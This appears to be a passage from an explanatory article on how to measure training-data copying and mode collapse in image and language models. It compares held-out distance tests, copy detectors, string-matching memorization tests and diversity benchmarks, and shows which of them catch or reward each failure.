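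In a test with poems, the base model of Tulu 3 70B had a diversity score of 45.4%. With direct requests, the score was 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO. With verbalized sampling after DPO, it was about 30%, or 66.8% of the base model's diversity. Across poems, stories and jokes, verbalized sampling raised diversity to 1.6 to 2.1 times the level of direct requests. The basic version of the method slightly reduced quality, mainly in smaller models.

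Asking a model for a probability with each answer may add little to the benefit of asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling, which requests these probabilities, with asking a model for all the answers to a question. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers, the simple request covered 92.8% of the possible answers and the original verbalized prompt covered 77.6%. Much of that gap came from putting the instructions in the system prompt, the general instructions that precede a conversation. When the instructions were in the same place for both methods, adding probabilities changed coverage by between −6 and +6 points across GPT-4o and Llama 8B.

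The broader claim that prompts can increase variety has better support. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) found that prompting reliably made answers differ more in meaning, while min-p sampling, which discards tokens much less likely than the most likely one, did not.

A model can give a varied list of answers in each conversation and still repeat the same list across conversations. If it gives every user the same five jokes and each user picks one at random, two users will pick the same joke 20% of the time. The jokes may also be old, since a prompt that draws out more of what a model learned in pretraining can also draw out more of what it memorized. One of the paper's examples of more varied output is that sad coffee is called "depresso", a pun that was already in wide circulation.

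## Which evaluations detect copying and which reward it

Developers have to measure copying and mode collapse to find out whether a remedy has worked. Many standard scores detect neither failure, and on some of them a generator that copies its training set gets the best result.

Scoring outputs one at a time cannot reveal mode collapse because the score for one picture does not depend on the others, as Theis noted of memoryless metrics. The repeater, which returns the same ten new pictures over and over, therefore scores as well on average as the sampler, which draws a fresh picture each time.

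Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025, *NoveltyBench*) looked at 67 recent benchmark papers for language models and found that over 90% scored a single output per prompt, which can't measure how much a model's outputs to the same prompt vary. Bajaj (2026, *Evaluation Blindness*) cites a case in which a system's accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five rounds of evaluation while the diversity of its outputs fell by a factor of 6.5.

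A score for closeness to the training data can rank a copier first. The simplest such score is the average distance from each output to its nearest training example, and the replayer, which returns one of its 1,000 training photographs at random, gets a perfect zero. The replayer also has an advantage on FID when researchers calculate it against the training set. Suppose one image feature has a standard deviation of 3 and each generator makes 1,000 pictures. The squared difference between the generated mean and the training mean is then 0.009 on average for the replayer and 0.018 for the sampler. The sampler does worse because the training set is itself a random sample, so its mean differs by chance from the true mean, and only the replayer reproduces that difference.

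Calculating FID against a held-out set removes most of this advantage but still doesn't expose the copying. A generator that returned each training photograph once would match the held-out set as well as a perfect sampler, since both sets of outputs would be 1,000 random draws from the reference distribution. Meehan and colleagues tested this with a generator that picks a training point and adds an adjustable amount of noise. As they reduced the noise below the level that best fitted the reference distribution, the outputs became near-copies, but FID barely changed. Two other common measures, which check whether the generated and real data occupy the same regions, barely changed either.

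### Comparing distances with a held-out set

Meehan and colleagues' test pairs each of m generated items with each of n held-out items and counts the pairs in which the generated item lies farther from its nearest training example than the held-out item does from its own. If the generator matches the reference, this count, U, averages mn/2, with a standard deviation of √(mn(m + n + 1)/12). Subtracting mn/2 from U and dividing by the standard deviation gives a score, Z.

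A strongly negative Z indicates copying. A value below −5 would occur by chance about once in 3.5 million tests.

With 100 items of each kind, U should be about 5,000, with a standard deviation of 409. The replayer's U is 0, so its Z is −12.2. For Z to reach −5, the generated item must be farther away in fewer than about 30% of pairs. With 1,000 items of each kind, anything below 43.5% is enough. Z therefore measures the strength of the evidence, and researchers need the percentage to judge how serious the copying is.

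Bad outputs can hide copies in the average, so Meehan and colleagues group similar training examples into cells, calculate Z in each cell, and average the results. Each cell needs at least 20 generated and 20 held-out items. For one model of handwritten digits, Z was −8.54 in one cell and +3.30 in another. This method helps only if the copies and the bad outputs fall in different cells.

They also tested BigGAN on photographs of coffee, soap bubbles and schooners. The average Z was below zero at nearly every setting, although the generated and real images were roughly similar by FID. They could use only three cells per class because each class had 50 held-out photographs.

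*Preserving Privacy in GANs Against Membership Inference Attack* (Shateri, Messina and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler measure, the average held-out distance divided by the average generated distance. A ratio above 1 suggests memorization, but a few very bad outputs can hide a lot of copying. Suppose held-out items are 0.3 from the training set on average, 90% of the outputs are exact copies, and the rest are 4.0 away. The generated average is then 0.4 and the ratio is 0.75, which suggests no copying. Comparing generated and held-out items in pairs would reveal the copying, because the generated item is farther from the training set in only 10% of pairs.

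### Identifying individual copies

The held-out comparison shows that a model copies, but not which of its outputs are copies. To identify them, Gu et al. and Bonnaire et al. used the one-third rule, which flags an output if its distance to the nearest training image is less than a third of its distance to the second-nearest.

This cut-off suits images better than data with few dimensions. If training examples are spread evenly around a new real item in d dimensions, the chance that its ratio falls below 1/3 is about (1/3)^d. The rule would therefore wrongly flag about a third of new items when the data are points on a line, but only about 1 in 59,000 in ten dimensions.

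The ratio also fails on duplicated training images, the images diffusion models copy most. If the training set contains the same photograph twice, a near-copy is equally far from both, so its ratio is 1. Researchers therefore need to remove duplicates from the comparison set before computing the ratio.

Pixel distances miss copies with a different crop or colouring. Copy-detection networks such as SSCD turn each picture into a list of numbers that such changes barely affect. Researchers then find the most similar training image and count the output as a copy if the similarity exceeds a threshold. There is no standard threshold, and the tests of Stable Diffusion used values as far apart as 0.3 and 0.7.

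*Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation* (Chen, Vice and colleagues, 2026) detects copies by combining features for local detail, overall content and texture. The detector flags a pair of images as a copy if their combined similarity exceeds 0.938, the cut-off that gave the best accuracy on about 200 copied and 1,000 uncopied pairs. Only about 25 of the pairs were near-exact copies. The uncopied pairs were easy to classify because each paired a generated image with a random training image of the same class. In real use, a detector compares each output with the training images most like it, so false alarms are more likely.

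False alarms matter because copies are usually rare. If one output in 1,000 is a copy, and a detector finds every copy but also flags 1% of the other outputs, about ten of every eleven outputs it flags will not be copies.

Different distance measures also flag different images. Ross and colleagues generated 50,000 pictures from each of two models trained on CIFAR-10 and looked for copies using SSCD and a pixel distance adjusted for how crowded the nearby training data are. For one model, the 250 closest matches by each measure hardly overlapped, giving just under 500 different pictures in total. Both measures missed many copies, so the researchers labelled the closest matches by hand.

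### Counting repeats and checking coverage

Counting repeats in a batch requires no training data. If the replayer produces 40 outputs, the chance that they are all different is

(1 − 1/1,000) × (1 − 2/1,000) × … × (1 − 39/1,000) ≈ 0.45,

so the batch contains a repeat about 55% of the time. With 100 outputs, the figure is over 99%. The repeater must repeat itself within 11 outputs, because it has only ten pictures. But a replayer with a million training photographs would produce a repeat in only about one batch of 40 in 1,300. The birthday test that Arora and Zhang used on GANs relies on the same arithmetic and needs much larger batches for large collections.

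Coverage tests check whether a generator produces each kind of reference item often enough. Meehan and colleagues suggest comparing the share of generated items in each cell with the share of held-out items. If a cell contains 10% of 500 held-out photographs but only 2% of 500 generated ones, the difference is 5.3 standard errors, far too large to be due to chance. With 50 cells, the repeater fails because it leaves at least 40 empty. The replayer passes because its training photographs cover the reference about as well as any other 1,000 would.

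### Matching strings in text

Developers of language models usually test for copying by giving a model 50 tokens from a training document and checking whether it produces the next 50. Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes running this test on over 700,000 documents. An exact match requires all 50 tokens to be right, while an approximate match allows some differences. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) explains that researchers can measure these differences by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one string into the other.

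Exact matching alone misses most of the memorization that these tests find. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) reports that approximate memorization was about 24 times as common as exact memorization in Google's Gemma 3 models, though the overall rate was much lower than in earlier models. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports no detectable memorization in about a million samples. Google trained the VaultGemma model with differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one training example can affect the trained model.

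Tests for copied text need a held-out baseline, just as tests for copied images do. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia passages. The model correctly produced the next ten tokens for 7.54% of passages from its training data, but also for 1.84% of comparable passages it had never trained on. About a quarter of the apparent memorization was therefore just predictable text. A 50-token match is stronger evidence of memorization, because the model must get the first ten tokens right and then 40 more.

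Some prompts make the test meaningless. When Cooper and colleagues asked a model to repeat a passage included in the prompt, it did so equally often for training and non-training text. They also tried an earlier method, which searches for a short prompt that makes a model produce a chosen sentence. It worked on a famous quotation from hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also on a remark a basketball player made long after the model's training ended.

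Their remedy is to set the threshold using unseen passages. They score each passage by how probable the model finds its true continuation, and calculate

p = (1 + number of unseen passages that score at least as high) / (number of unseen passages + 1).

With 99 unseen passages and a false-positive rate of 5%, a suspected training passage must score higher than the fifth-highest unseen one. The lowest false-positive rate possible with 99 passages is 1%.

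A passage that meets this standard may still never be generated. For 50-token passages from books, the thresholds for Llama 3.1 70B were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, so a passage with a probability of 10⁻²⁰ would count as memorized even though nobody could sample it in practice. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) points out that these tests also undercount memorization, because they search only part of what a model has learned and a longer opening can reveal more.

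*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) separates what a model can reproduce from what it tends to reproduce. One measure takes the copying rate with ordinary prompts and divides it by the sum of that rate and the rate with prompts that contain training text. If the rates are 1% and 9%, the score is 0.1. In one test, a model called Comma produced a long match in 2.15% of its outputs. The matches came from 3.1% of the prompts, each of which produced a match in about 70% of attempts. A test that samples many prompts once each will therefore find more of the copying than one that samples a few prompts many times.

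### What each test finds in the four generators

The string search in the table applies to text versions of the same generators.

| Test | Replayer | Repeater | Nonsense generator | Sampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score from the original judge | Missed | Missed | Missed | Passes |
| FID against the training set | Gets the best score | Caught | Usually caught | Passes |
| Distances compared with a held-out set | Caught | Unreliable | Too far from the data | Passes |
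| Distance ratio below 1/3 | Caught | Missed | Missed | Passes |
| Copy-detection features | Caught | Missed | Missed | Passes |
| Repeats among 40 outputs | Caught 55% of the time | Caught | Missed | Passes |
| Coverage of the reference | Missed | Caught | Usually caught | Passes |
| Long matching strings | Caught | Missed | Missed | Passes |
| People rating one output at a time | Missed | Missed | Caught | Passes |

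The held-out comparison is unreliable for the repeater because it assumes the outputs are independent. A thousand outputs from the repeater contain only ten different pictures. If those ten happen to lie slightly closer to the training set than usual, Z becomes strongly negative. With 1,000 held-out photographs, Z would fall below −5 about a quarter of the time, even though the repeater copies nothing. Researchers should therefore check for repeated outputs before using this comparison.

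### Benchmarks for repeated answers

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark contains 1,100 prompts, 1,000 of them from real conversations with ChatGPT, and each prompt has many good answers. Each model answers every prompt ten times. A classifier trained on 1,000 pairs of answers that the researchers labelled then groups answers together if a user who had read one would gain little from another. The main score is the number of groups. The classifier agreed with human labels on 79% of test pairs, so the counts are approximate.

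| Model | Different answers out of 10 | Usefulness out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |

Repeated answers earn no credit in the usefulness score, and later answers count less because a user may stop reading. A model that gave the same perfect answer ten times would score 2.24. Llama 3.2 1B gave the most varied answers but had a low usefulness score, so much of its variety probably came from poor answers. The researchers also wrote eight answers to each of 100 prompts, and these were more varied than most models' answers. All the models in the table date from 2024, so the figures don't describe current ones.

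The benchmark does not check for copying. A text version of the replayer that stored 1,000 clearly different jokes from its training set would average 9.96 different answers out of ten.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested whether different models also give the same answers. They collected 50 answers from every model to each of 100 open-ended requests from real users. The main results cover 25 models. They measured similarity in meaning with a neural network, much as Karouzos and colleagues did. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a social media page.

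For comparison, answers to unrelated requests had a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2. This baseline is very low, because any two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* used a stricter baseline: pairs of answers that express different ideas in response to the same request. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs scored above 0.8. In the original data, 61.2% of all same-request pairs scored above 0.8 with one sampling method, which is two to three times as many. The models therefore do repeat ideas, but less than the similarity scores suggest.

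Jiang and colleagues also took the 50 most similar answers to each request and found that they came from about eight models on average. That number would be one if the models had nothing in common and about 22 if they were indistinguishable. Nobody has made the same measurement with 25 different people.

The reanalysis also tested 15 newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on metaphors about 12 topics. The average similarity within a model was 0.805, so by this measure newer models were no more varied. The models compared time to a river in 80.5% of their metaphors about it. Whether this is mode collapse depends on how often people would choose a river.

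The researchers tried to crowdsource human answers as a baseline, but did not use the answers because they suspected that language models had written most of them. They recommend collecting human judgements of how similar answers are, then checking which automatic measure agrees best with those judgements.

Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared the averages with scores from reward models and AI judges. The agreement was weaker among answers that people rated about equally good. Some of this drop is expected, because small differences in quality are harder to measure. But if a reward model scores equally good answers differently, optimizing for its scores still favours the higher-scoring ones.

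### A minimal set of tests

A small set of tests can cover all three failures, but some need data that only the developer has.

| Failure | Test | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting the judge | Have people rate a random sample of outputs | Outputs |
| Mode collapse | Sample each prompt many times and calculate the collision ratio | Outputs, and several human answers to each prompt |
| Copying in images | Compare distances with a held-out set, then label the closest matches by hand | Outputs, the training set and a held-out set |
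| Copying in text | Compare continuations of training passages with continuations of unseen ones | The model, passages from its training data, and similar passages written after its training ended |

For image models, coverage is a useful addition to the collision ratio, because a model can vary its images for each prompt and still leave out whole categories. Measuring coverage requires reference images but no training data.

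Outsiders can run the text test on a commercial model if they have a passage they suspect was in its training data, such as a chapter of a published book. Sampling reveals only the passages the model reproduces fairly often. To find the rest, they need the probability the model gives each token.

Copying in images is harder to test from outside because most developers don't publish their training sets. Ross and colleagues offer a partial alternative for open models. They estimate how many independent ways a picture could change and still be something the model would produce. An exact copy allows almost no changes. In Stable Diffusion v1.5, 86 memorized images tended to have lower estimates than about 4,250 other images, though the two groups overlapped. Simple pictures also get low estimates, so a low estimate is a reason to look for a source image but doesn't prove that one exists.
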